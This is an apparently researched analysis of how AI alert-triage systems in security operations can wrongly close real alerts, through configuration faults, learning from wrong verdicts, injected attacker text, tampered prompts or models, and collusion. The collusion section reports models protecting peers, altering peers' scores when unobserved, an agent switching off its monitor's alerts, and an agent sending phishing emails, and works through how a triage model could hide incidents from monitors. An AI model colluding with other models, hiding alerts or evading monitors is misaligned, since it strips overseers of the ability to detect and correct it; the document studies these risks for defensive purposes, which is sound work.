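Wrong closures can cluster around one type of alert even in systems that nobody suspects of protecting the attacker. Of the 26 attack alerts that all five designs in ALERT-BENCH missed, 20 came from WordPress scanning, and AIDA closed every alert about scanning for other services. A model that was deliberately suppressing warnings would presumably also close alerts about one subject more often than others, so a cluster alone does not show that the suppression was deliberate.

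The model's written reasons also may not show whether it closed an alert deliberately. An agent could write "The search found no related activity" after an honest but inadequate search, or as an excuse. Comparing otherwise identical alerts would give better evidence of intent, for example if a model closed alerts about itself more often than alerts about an unrelated system.

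## How faults and outside interference make a triage system hide alerts

A triage system that works as designed still closes some real alerts. It can close many more if someone misconfigures it, if it learns from wrong verdicts, if text written by an attacker influences it, or if someone tampers with the model or its instructions. Anthropic has disclosed a large configuration fault that hid warnings for eleven months. There is much less evidence on tampering, and most of it comes from attacks on other kinds of software.

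### Anthropic's eleven months without filters or flags

Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, the safeguards did not work on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's explanation, from its August 2026 Risk Report, that the contractors' traffic carried a software setting intended only for internal use. The setting switched off both blocking and logging, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer.

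About 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, roughly 400,000 a day. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledges that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

The fault occurred before triage. The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run on this traffic, whereas Clubic's French news report *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes a setting that disabled the classifiers' blocking and the logging of their alerts. So either the classifiers produced no alerts, or the alerts were lost before anyone could triage them. In both cases, the effect for Anthropic's staff was the same as if a triage system had closed every alert about these contractors.

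A sudden drop in alerts may reveal a fault that starts on a particular day. Here the safeguards had been off for this traffic since Anthropic introduced them, so staff had no earlier alert level to compare with. However, red-teaming exercises in the same traffic were deliberately sending harmful requests that should have set off alerts. These requests could have served as seeded alerts if someone had checked whether the alerts arrived.

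Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so after finding the fault it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from other contractor traffic. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the fault increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

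The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this check. Anthropic names a red-teaming job as a way a threat actor could have got in, and harmful requests look like ordinary work in that job. If 35 of the 378 transcripts had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about 5% of the time. A reviewer who opened one might also have mistaken it for a benign trigger.

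Another failure on the same platforms came to light sooner. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Several people knew about the misused key and any of them could reveal it, but there may be nobody who knows about a wrong setting.

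Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider these platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar undiscovered faults exist. Mowshowitz agrees, and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that the person had found a route that bypassed them. Anthropic is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than intended.

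### Smaller faults with the same effect

A fault inside the triage system can be much harder to recognise because the system keeps running and gives plausible reasons for closing alerts. Suppose an administrator changes some permissions and the triage agent can no longer read part of the logs. Its searches may then return nothing instead of an error message. In the ALERT-BENCH test, the ReAct design closed almost all the attack alerts for which its searches found no records. If it behaved the same way after such a change, it would close nearly every real alert that depended on those logs. Each closure would carry an accurate note that the agent had found no related activity.

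Missing background facts can do similar damage. CORTEX takes no action on a new account that has no directory record, which may be sensible when only one record is missing. But if the directory stopped supplying records altogether, CORTEX would set aside every new-account alert until someone repaired the connection.

Some faults begin as correct decisions. A SOC might tell its triage system to close alerts from one server during weekend maintenance, and then forget to remove the instruction. The closures are correct during the maintenance, but afterward the instruction could hide an attack on the server until someone reviews the list of exceptions.

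An administrator, a vendor's engineer or an expired password could cause any of these faults without an attacker's involvement. An intruder who arrived during the fault would benefit without knowing about it.

### How wrong verdicts teach a system to close more

Many triage systems learn from past closures, so a wrong closure can affect later alerts, and one mistake can become permanent. Suppose a system automatically closes an alert if at least nine of the last ten similar alerts were closed, and otherwise sends it to an analyst. Of the last ten, eight were closed and two, including the oldest, were escalated.

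1. An alert about a real intruder arrives. Eight is below the limit, so an analyst sees it. The analyst is busy and closes it as harmless.
2. The new closure replaces the oldest verdict, an escalation. The history now shows nine closures out of ten.
3. The next similar alert closes automatically, and that closure also enters the history.
4. After at most nine more alerts, the remaining escalation drops out. The history then shows ten closures out of ten, and the system appears to have excellent grounds for closing this type of alert.

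If the analyst had escalated the alert in step 1, the count would have stayed at eight, and analysts would have kept seeing these alerts.

Letting the system learn only from people's verdicts would not help in this example. The count would stay at nine because analysts no longer see this type of alert, so they cannot supply the verdict that would lower it. The SOC has to send some of these alerts to a person despite the system's advice, as REFINE does when it samples closed alerts. Discarding old verdicts also helps. Elastic's enrichment queries fetch only cases that analysts closed in the past 30 days, so an old mistake eventually drops out unless analysts repeat it.

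The first wrong verdict could come from an honest analyst, an insider, or an intruder using an analyst's account. If the system keeps treating its own closures as evidence, the loop would continue after that person had left, and nothing in the system's ordinary operation would stop it.

Some vendors collect feedback from many customers. Cloudflare's *Bot Feedback Loop* describes how certain customers report web requests that the company's bot-detection software scored wrongly. Cloudflare analyses the reports and uses them to train its next model. Detection comes before triage, but this software could learn a similar bias. People mistaken for bots may complain, while undetected bots don't, so the reports probably contain too few missed bots, although Cloudflare's analysis may correct for this.

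AI systems can also give each other feedback. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse immediately after responding. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that this uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both systems miss. Training either system on the other's verdicts could raise their agreement without fixing those shared misses.

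The best real example of wrong verdicts causing harm comes from Anthropic's training environments, where reviewers dismissed correct flags and so kept flawed tasks in use for longer. Those dismissals affected the model in training, not the system that raised the flags. The triage studies discussed earlier don't follow a system as it repeatedly learns from its own decisions to close alerts, so they cannot show how quickly its miss rate would rise.

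### Text that attackers supply

A triage model reads logs that contain text written by outsiders, and that text can change its verdict. In a 2026 study of an older, small model, attempts to influence the model this way succeeded 26.6% of the time on average without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence. These averages include tasks other than closing alerts, so they are not miss rates, and they may not hold for newer models. The text stays in the stored log, but an analyst would find it only by reopening the alert.

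### A tampered model, prompt or update

Someone who can change the triage model or its prompt (its written instructions) can influence many verdicts at once. That person could be a SOC administrator, a vendor employee, or an intruder with either one's access. In the Hugging Face incident, agents read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, though OpenAI reports no altered alerts.

Chen and colleagues' results show that changing a prompt can suppress alerts even when nobody intends harm. After GEPA rewrote the prompt to improve accuracy, the model agreed with the analysts more often but escalated far fewer of the password alerts that the analysts had escalated. A SOC that tracked only the agreement rate would have seen the change as an improvement, whether an optimiser or a saboteur had made it.

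Changing the model can have an even larger effect. With the same prompt, AIDA caught most attack alerts using GPT-4.1 but fewer than one in ten using Llama 3.1 8B. A vendor is unlikely to make such a drastic swap, but the result shows why a SOC cannot assume its old test results still apply after an update.

An attacker might also corrupt a model during training. Anthropic calls misalignment "engineered" if someone caused it on purpose, and Mowshowitz notes that this includes planting harmful training data. Anthropic's August Risk Report rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, but that rating concerns catastrophic harm from Anthropic's own models, so a SOC cannot use it to estimate how likely its triage product is to hide an alert.

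Keeping unwanted data out of training is difficult even without an attacker. Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review part of the August report before publication. The Next Web reports that the model criticised the draft as too reassuring, pointing out that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair. The leaks were accidental and don't show that an outsider could plant data.

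A fault or an attack at a supplier can reach all its customers at once. The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts all happened in evaluations from one outside partner, The Next Web reported. The partner's configuration error affected only one customer but caused trouble several times. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

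In the 3CX attack, attackers deliberately tampered with a supplier's software, but security software on customers' machines still raised alerts, and a customer asked about them in public. A tampered triage update could close the alerts that prompt such questions. Comparing notes would not help customers who all used the same triage product, because the alerts would be missing from all their queues. A customer with a different product, or an outside victim, might be the first to notice.

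AI agents have also attempted attacks of this kind. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) summarises an incident during cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 invented identities, sent phishing emails and tried to persuade a developer to approve malicious code for a real open-source project. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour, but a change to a triage prompt might not produce any unusual traffic.

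These cases make tampering with a triage product plausible, but none of them involved a triage product. They can't be used to estimate how often such tampering happens or how long it would last. The duration would depend partly on whether the supplier replaced the tampered version with a clean one, which a routine update could do without anyone learning of the problem.

A SOC that suspects tampering might struggle to locate it. Keven Knight, chief executive of Talion Cyber Security, argues that decisions become harder to trace when several tools and AI systems contribute to them, each with its own logic. He offers no data, but a missing alert could be due to a filter in the SIEM, the triage vendor's prompt or another company's language model, and the SOC may have access to the settings of only one of them.

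## When the triage model has reason to hide alerts about itself or other models

An AI system that triages alerts about AI agents may be a copy of the agent it is judging, or a close relative. If it favours that agent over the people it reports to, this is collusion. The incidents described earlier include no confirmed case of a triage model doing this. The concern rests on an argument with four premises:

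1. The triage model handles alerts about itself, its copies or related models.
2. It can tell which alerts these are.
3. It has some aim that closing them would serve.
4. Nobody rechecks what it closes.

If all four premises are true, real incidents could go unnoticed even though the detector worked. AI developers' own documents establish the first premise for their internal monitoring. The third is the most disputed.

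### Whether the model sees such alerts and can recognise them

At Anthropic, Claude models monitor Claude agents and filter the resulting flags, and OpenAI monitors its coding agents with one of its most powerful models. Two copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers set by training), but a copy doing triage doesn't remember what another copy did in a coding session and gains nothing directly by hiding its misconduct. The triage copy would have a reason to hide it only if it cared what happened to its copies, or shared a goal with them that would be harder to achieve if people shut them down.

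The first premise applies less to an ordinary SOC, where most alerts concern human intruders, employees and conventional software. But AI agents caused the port-sweep alert at OpenAI on 27 June, and SOCs will probably see more such alerts as companies give agents access to their networks. A triage product built on the same model as a customer's agents would then be assessing alerts about other instances of that model, perhaps without the customer realising.

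A triage model may find it difficult to tell from a network alert that a related model caused it. A port-sweep alert lists addresses and times, and OpenAI's responders had to trace the alert to find its cause. A trajectory contains much more of the agent's own writing. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 recognised text it had written and models preferred text from related systems.

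If all of a developer's agents belong to the same family as the triage model, every alert concerns a relative, so the model doesn't need to recognize which alerts do. It only needs to tell real alerts from false ones, since closing a false alert hides nothing. Triage already requires that skill, so a model that is good at triage has most of the ability it would need to hide warnings about its relatives.

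### What aim a closed alert would serve

Experiments provide the strongest evidence that models may protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that all the models it evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted against their users' goals to protect another model. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting other models. In some cases, a model assigned to grade its peers altered their scores only when it thought people were not watching.

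Grading a peer model is similar to triaging an alert about one, because in both tasks an honest verdict could lead people to shut that model down. But the experiments used constructed scenarios, and the finding that every model did this at least sometimes doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary work.

A second article in Fortune (2026) gives the researchers' tentative explanations. The models may be copying a human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers, may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may have something resembling "AI solidarity".

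There is also evidence against collusion. Anthropic tested Claude as a monitor of another instance of itself and observed no concerning behaviour. In real use, Anthropic's monitoring pipeline, whose monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reported several of the most important dangerous actions that Claude Mythos Preview took, as well as several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. These results make it unlikely that Claude models always protect each other, but they don't rule out selective protection, because people can count only the incidents they learn about.

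Developers mostly attribute their models' misbehaviour to an excessive drive to finish the task. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, written for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, argues that the problems it found come from this drive and aren't evidence of a hidden goal. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, describes the main type of misalignment there as an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it.

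METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It treats Opus 4.6's cheating and similar failures as weak evidence that the model has some misaligned goals, though not a coherent hidden plan. METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. However, the two sets of tests used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating.

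A model could also suppress alerts without any loyalty to other models. If a developer rewards a triage model for keeping the queue short, closing a real alert helps it earn that reward, whether or not the alert concerns a related model. The coding agent that switched off its monitor's alerts on 3 October may have interpreted too literally an instruction not to send messages.

A model could develop the aim of protecting other models in several ways. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update lists the main sources of misalignment it considers. Training may reward a bad behaviour directly, or reward a mild fault that develops into a worse one. A model may also retain a habit from its initial training on large amounts of text. Anthropic thinks such a habit is why Claude models have sometimes resorted to blackmail. A tendency to protect other models could have the same origin if the models are copying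 people.

### Whether anyone rechecks the closures

Anthropic's second-stage filter came close to meeting the fourth premise in spring 2026. According to the April update, it discarded 95% of the flags from one of the two monitors, and a summarising tool then gave a researcher about 30 transcript summaries a week. Anthropic had tested this second stage once, by mixing five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researcher.

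Five cases are weak evidence of how well a filter works. A filter that let through only half of such transcripts would still let through at least four out of five about 19% of the time. Anthropic also changed the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, and in tests for the August report it found that the filters discarded many correct flags.

OpenAI has a partial safeguard. Williams says that several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory, so a mistake by one of them need not be final. But if a single model later filters or rates the flags from all the monitors, that model can suppress a warning even when several monitors raised it.

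### Closing one alert and hiding a whole incident

A triage model needs much less skill to close one alert wrongly than to carry out an attack. It only has to choose the wrong label and give a plausible reason. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had to escape their test environment and then find weaknesses in another company's systems.

Some of the evidence that current models cannot hide misbehaviour is reassuring about long operations but weaker for alert triage, because closing an alert takes only one decision. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong or deleted files by accident, and infers that it was not reliable enough to keep a goal hidden across many monitored conversations. When instructed to complete a side task without attracting attention, the model succeeded 18% of the time.

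The model's written reasoning may not reveal the decision either. Without writing out its reasoning, Opus 4.6 solved about half of the maths problems that take a person roughly two and a half minutes. Choosing a label when the evidence is already in the prompt may require no more thought than that. METR also criticised Anthropic for having too few direct measurements of what its models can do without visible reasoning. Newer models may be able to do more, and Anthropic says the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

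Anthropic classifies its eight routes to catastrophe by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult each act would be. None explicitly mentions hiding alerts, but the closest is quietly doing safety research badly, which would take many simple acts. Anthropic rates monitoring as only a weak protection against this and relies mainly on evidence that the model isn't inclined to do it. A similar argument for trusting a triage model would depend heavily on the third premise being false.

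Hiding an entire incident is harder than closing one alert. The model has to recognise every relevant alert and treat them all the same way in separate runs, without remembering its earlier decisions. Suppose it wrongly closes each alert with a probability of 90%, and each decision is independent of the others:

| Alerts from the incident | Chance that the model closes all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
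| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

One escalated alert might expose the incident, so a noisy attack like the one on NCSA's database would be hard to hide. But as with Anthropic's filter, the decisions may not be independent. Copies of a model tend to respond similarly to similar alerts, so they could close all 100 without communicating.

The model would also need to give a believable reason for each alert it hid. METR noticed that Opus 4.6 often excused incomplete work by calling a problem "expected" or "directionally correct", and such excuses would not look unusual in a triage note. However, Anthropic read some of its monitors' reasoning traces, judged them reasonably faithful, and believes the monitors disclose what they notice.

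Anthropic also expects that a model which attempted serious harm once would probably try again, which would give the monitors more than one chance to catch it. Its argument treats the decisions to attack as roughly independent. If a model makes an average of one attempt over some period, the probabilities are:

- no attempts: 37%
- exactly one attempt: 37%
- two or more attempts: 26%

Anthropic points out that the model is then more likely than not to make either no attempts or at least two, but this includes the cases with no attempts. Among cases with at least one attempt, 58% have exactly one (37 ÷ 63). If the model makes three attempts on average, about 84% of the cases with at least one attempt have more than one. The argument is therefore much stronger for a model that misbehaves often than for one that rarely does.

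### How a small class of incidents can disappear

The overall performance of a triage system can look normal even if it closes nearly every alert of one kind. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of real incidents and triage passes 95% of those flags to people. The share of incidents that reaches people is

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

Now suppose that 1% of the flags about real incidents concern one kind of behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own oversight, and that triage passes only 10% of those flags but treats the rest as before.

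| Kind of incident | Share of real flags | Monitor flags | Triage passes | Reaches people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with oversight | 1% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Everything else | 99% | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |

The overall pass rate is now

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.9415.

It has fallen only from 95% to about 94.2%, although 91% of the tampering incidents no longer reach anyone.

The fall would be hard to notice even if the developer knew which flags were real. Out of 1,000 real flags, triage would normally pass about 950, typically varying by about seven through chance. With the fault, it would pass about 941 or 942. In practice the developer doesn't know how many flags are real, and most of the flags it counts are false positives, which make the change even harder to see.

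If the monitor caught every tampering incident instead of 90%, the share that reached people would rise only from 9% to 10%. With the original monitor, raising the triage pass rate for these flags from 10% back to 95% would increase that share to 85.5%.

### The same result without intent

The calculation is the same whatever the reason for the low pass rate. Triage might discard tampering flags to protect another model or because the flags look like a common false positive. If the monitor and the triage model share training data or come from the same family, they may also misunderstand the same behaviour. The monitor might then flag only the clearest cases, and triage might accept the agent's innocent explanation for most of those.

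Anthropic's April update describes two cases in which automated triage suppressed real warnings. In both, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged the incidents, but the later stages did not bring them to the researcher's attention. Anthropic says it would have wanted to see them, and thinks they were probably missed because the second stage concentrated on the main routes to catastrophe. The incidents were less serious than the break-ins discussed earlier, and there is no sign that the triage deliberately protected Mythos Preview.

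Models can also be biased towards their own work without any plan to deceive. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models and found that they often judged an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier work in the same conversation. In one setting, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

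The bias also made it harder for models to tell good work from bad. When models assessed code in a fresh conversation, they almost always rated working code higher than failing code, scoring 0.99 where chance is 0.5. When they wrote the code and rated it in the same response, the score fell to 0.89. Ratings rose more for bad code than for good code, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not correct the problem.

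These findings are partly reassuring for alert triage. Telling a model that the action came from the same model was not enough to cause the bias, and a separate triage system normally reads an alert in a fresh conversation. The bias is a bigger concern when an agent reviews its own work before continuing. Khullar and colleagues think the bias probably has a different cause from deliberate collusion, but point out that the consequences are similar.

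### Which model should do the monitoring

In an online discussion with Williams, one critic objected to OpenAI's decision to use its most powerful model as a monitor, asking why the latest model would report itself if it began to scheme. Developers monitor their models because they don't fully trust them, so using the same model as the monitor seems circular.

Williams agreed that collusion is a concern that OpenAI needs to watch for and measure. He still thought that, on balance, the strongest models should do most of the monitoring for now, with older models as additional checks. His reasons included the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI sees. A model that is too eager to finish a coding task has no evident reason to hide another agent's mistakes when its own task is to find them.

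The choice depends partly on how likely collusion is. Suppose a strong monitor catches 90% of incidents when it is honest and none when it colludes, while an older monitor catches 60% and never colludes. If c is the probability that the strong monitor colludes, it catches more incidents on average as long as

0.90 × (1 − c) > 0.60, which means c < 1/3.

Using both monitors would be better than using either alone. If their mistakes are independent and the strong monitor is honest, at least one of them catches an incident 96% of the time (1 − 0.10 × 0.40). If the strong monitor colludes, the older one still catches 60% of incidents. Running both takes more computation and produces more false positives, and the gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same incidents.

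The extra monitor is much less useful if a single triage model handles the flags from both. In the tampering example, where triage passes only 10% of the flags, two honest monitors would get 9.6% of the incidents to people, compared with 9% for the strong monitor alone. A developer worried about collusion would therefore need different models, or people, at the triage stage as well.

Older models may not be cheap or independent. Another participant in the discussion argued that some of OpenAI's recent models cost less to run than its older ones, and that small models trained to imitate a larger one could inherit its misalignment. Even honest weaker models may miss too much, as Llama 3.1 8B did in Tsegai and colleagues' triage system.

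METR recommends using several different language models for important reviews, such as scanning training environments, ideally with people checking the results. The reasoning also applies to triage. METR thinks whatever triggers misbehaviour in one model could plausibly affect its monitors too. That seems more likely if the monitors come from the same model family.

Whether another company's model would be safer depends on why models protect each other. If they favour their own copies or relatives, an unrelated model should be more neutral. If they avoid harming any AI agent, switching companies would not solve the problem. Switching could still help with ordinary mistakes, because a model trained differently might not misread the same alerts.

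### Anthropic's reasons for trusting Claude, and the objections

Anthropic considers it unlikely that Claude models have colluded to hide evidence of misalignment, mainly because researchers spent many hours reviewing transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by text search, or in other ways that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important problems that the scoring had missed and no signs that a model had deliberately tampered with scores.

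This is useful evidence because a colluding model could not have withheld the randomly chosen transcripts from the researchers. But the checks did not cover every assessment, and random samples are likely to contain few examples of rare misbehaviour.

Anthropic also ran a few tests that gave Claude a chance to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of the same model. Anthropic observed nothing concerning, but mostly relied on other Claude models to grade the results. In its April update, it acknowledged that these scenarios were probably not very realistic. METR expects models can recognise such tests as artificial, and considers the results not very informative unless Anthropic investigates how that recognition affects behaviour.

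A third source of evidence is a test of whether models grade their own work more favourably. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference for their own work, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest one when the grading was ambiguous and subjective. Anthropic was using Sonnet 4.5 to filter and summarise flags at the time, and deciding whether an agent's behaviour deserves attention can also be ambiguous and subjective. However, the preference was for Sonnet's own work, and most of the flags may have been about other Claude models.

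In the test, the models were also told that they were grading their own work. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model this doesn't by itself produce the bias they measured, so the test could miss a bias that appears when a model encounters its own work during a conversation. Anthropic describes this evidence as less direct than the rest.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR said it would have been less confident in its agreement about the risk if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

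METR's review was external but not fully independent of Anthropic. METR saw confidential material under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could request redactions or veto publication. According to METR, the only change was to reword one minor issue, and the information removed was not essential to any of its main conclusions.

Anthropic is confident partly because it has not seen the warning signs it would expect from a badly misaligned model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right that its models are not yet very good at misbehaving covertly. But he notes that much of the evidence comes from tests the models might recognise as tests, and he doubts the company would notice a problem, given how long it overlooked the break-ins during its cyber evaluations.

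Members of the US Congress raised a similar doubt in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, writing that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). However, the failure to detect the break-ins is not evidence that a Claude model hid an alert.

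## How wrongly closed alerts can be found, and what the checks cost

In most AI triage systems, the human reviewer usually cited as the safeguard reads the alerts the AI escalates but few of those it closes. Finding wrong closures therefore takes a deliberate check, such as reading a sample of closed alerts or sending test alerts through the system. Most checks take time that analysts could spend on open alerts.

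### What the person in the loop sees

Stellar Cyber advertises its triage software as having human oversight. The company reports that in customer trials the software closed 64% of alerts as false positives, sent 15% to analysts as true positives, and filed the rest as informational. On these figures, analysts would normally have seen only the 15% that the software selected.

A system could also give people a summary of the alerts it closed, but this would help only if the summary included the detail that would reveal a wrongly closed alert. A reviewer could easily approve a line such as "412 login alerts closed, all from known mail programs", which would look the same if one of the 412 came from an intruder.

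Human oversight can shrink as a system proves accurate. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an assistant called CyberAlly, which triaged alerts accurately enough that analysts came to intervene only when necessary. The paper presents this as a success, and it may well have been one, but analysts who work this way need a way to tell when they should intervene.

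In some designs, a person reviews every alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working SOC that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts the report, while the analyst makes the decision. Two researchers working in the SOC first tried it on their own alerts. Once they were comfortable relying on it to close tickets, they offered it to experienced analysts for optional use. This design saves time collecting evidence, but analysts still cannot keep up if each has thousands of alerts to decide.

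### How far analysts rely on AI verdicts

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems the machine did not flag. Approving a wrong recommendation to close an alert is an error of commission, while overlooking an attack because the system closed the alert itself is an error of omission.

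*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers, which lasted 79 minutes on average. The participants rated five risks of language models that the researchers had chosen, and over-reliance came out highest in almost all the interviews. One SOC manager said that people use the tool, see that it works, and eventually "skip the review, because it's easier", then skip it again.

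A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output, and blamed time pressure, fatigue, and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. The number who skip checks may be higher, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. Some participants also thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought models help junior staff most, so the people who benefit most may be less able to catch the mistakes.

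Researchers disagree about how much false alarms harm a SOC. Alahmadi and colleagues devoted a study to false alarms, whereas Kokulu and colleagues concluded in 2019 that they had no significant effect on the SOCs they examined. Thurner and colleagues think the main worry is shifting from false alarms to missed attacks as people hand more decisions to language models, a change one security chief described to them.

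Analysts may use language models more cautiously than this suggests. Thurner and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others, which examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at, and 31% of the queries were about what a command does. Few queries involved a high-stakes decision. However, these analysts chose when to ask, while a triage system gives a verdict on every alert.

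Controlled tests show that AI help improves analysts' work on average. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, reports that analysts using the company's agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as a control group, and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Part of the gain came from the agent sorting the queue. Putting real attacks at the front raises the number found per minute, whether or not analysts find the ones at the back.

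Dropzone AI, another vendor, reports that AI help made investigations 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* reports 148 participants.

An average gain can hide losses on difficult cases. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes an experiment in which people using a language model did better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against advanced attackers, they sometimes followed wrong suggestions and gave less reliable answers. None of these results measures how often an analyst would approve closing an alert about a real attack. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* calls studies of how confidence scores and similar signals affect escalation "scant".

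People also make mistakes without AI. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own workplace, including a scheduled scan, an unstable wireless connection and an infected file that security software had already quarantined. The analysts gave the right verdict 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the real cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly, so having senior staff do the checks may not solve the problem.

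Having analysts decide before they see the AI's verdict is one of the methods that *Trusting the Tool* lists for reducing over-reliance. It gives up much of the time that AI saves, so a SOC could probably use it only for a sample of alerts. Explanations are less dependable, because they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone, but can otherwise increase it. A closing note that links to the record of a scheduled backup is easier to check than a paragraph of plausible reasoning.

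### Reading a random sample of closed alerts

Suppose a system has closed 10,000 alerts, five of which were real, and an analyst reads 200 of them chosen at random. Each real alert has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ = 0.096, or roughly 10%.

For a 95% chance, the analyst must read a share f of the closed alerts such that

1 − (1 − f)⁵ = 0.95, which gives f ≈ 0.45.

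That is about 4,500 alerts. Reading them at 45 minutes each would take 3,375 hours, or about two working years. An analyst who could settle each one in five minutes from the evidence already attached would still need 375 hours.

Finding no mistakes in a sample of 200 closed alerts is weak evidence that the system made few. If the system had wrongly closed 148 of the 10,000 alerts, the sample would still miss them all about 5% of the time. A clean sample therefore rules out a very poor system but cannot distinguish between no mistakes and a hundred. The analyst checking the sample can also miss mistakes. If five of the 10,000 alerts were wrongly closed, and the analyst recognises only 80% of those that appear in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls from 10% to 8%.

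Random audits are much better at finding problems that affect many alerts. If a forgotten maintenance exception led the system to close 100 real alerts instead of five, the same sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one. Repeated audits can find rarer errors, but they take longer. If five in every 10,000 closures are wrong and the SOC audits 200 from each batch, it needs 30 batches, or 6,000 alerts, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. An intruder behind one of the first wrongly closed alerts would have had a long time to work by then.

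The SOC should not let the triage model choose the audit sample. A faulty or colluding model could leave out the alerts that matter, and the audit would then measure only the alerts the model selected.

### Choosing where to look

An audit can concentrate on the alerts where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 closed alerts concern administrator accounts or critical servers. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of the five real alerts by reading 200 in total, depending on how many of the five are among those 1,000.

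| Real alerts in the high-stakes group | 200 from all alerts | 150 high-stakes, 50 others | 200 high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of five | 10% | 48% | 59% |
| One of five | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| None | 10% | 3% | 0% |

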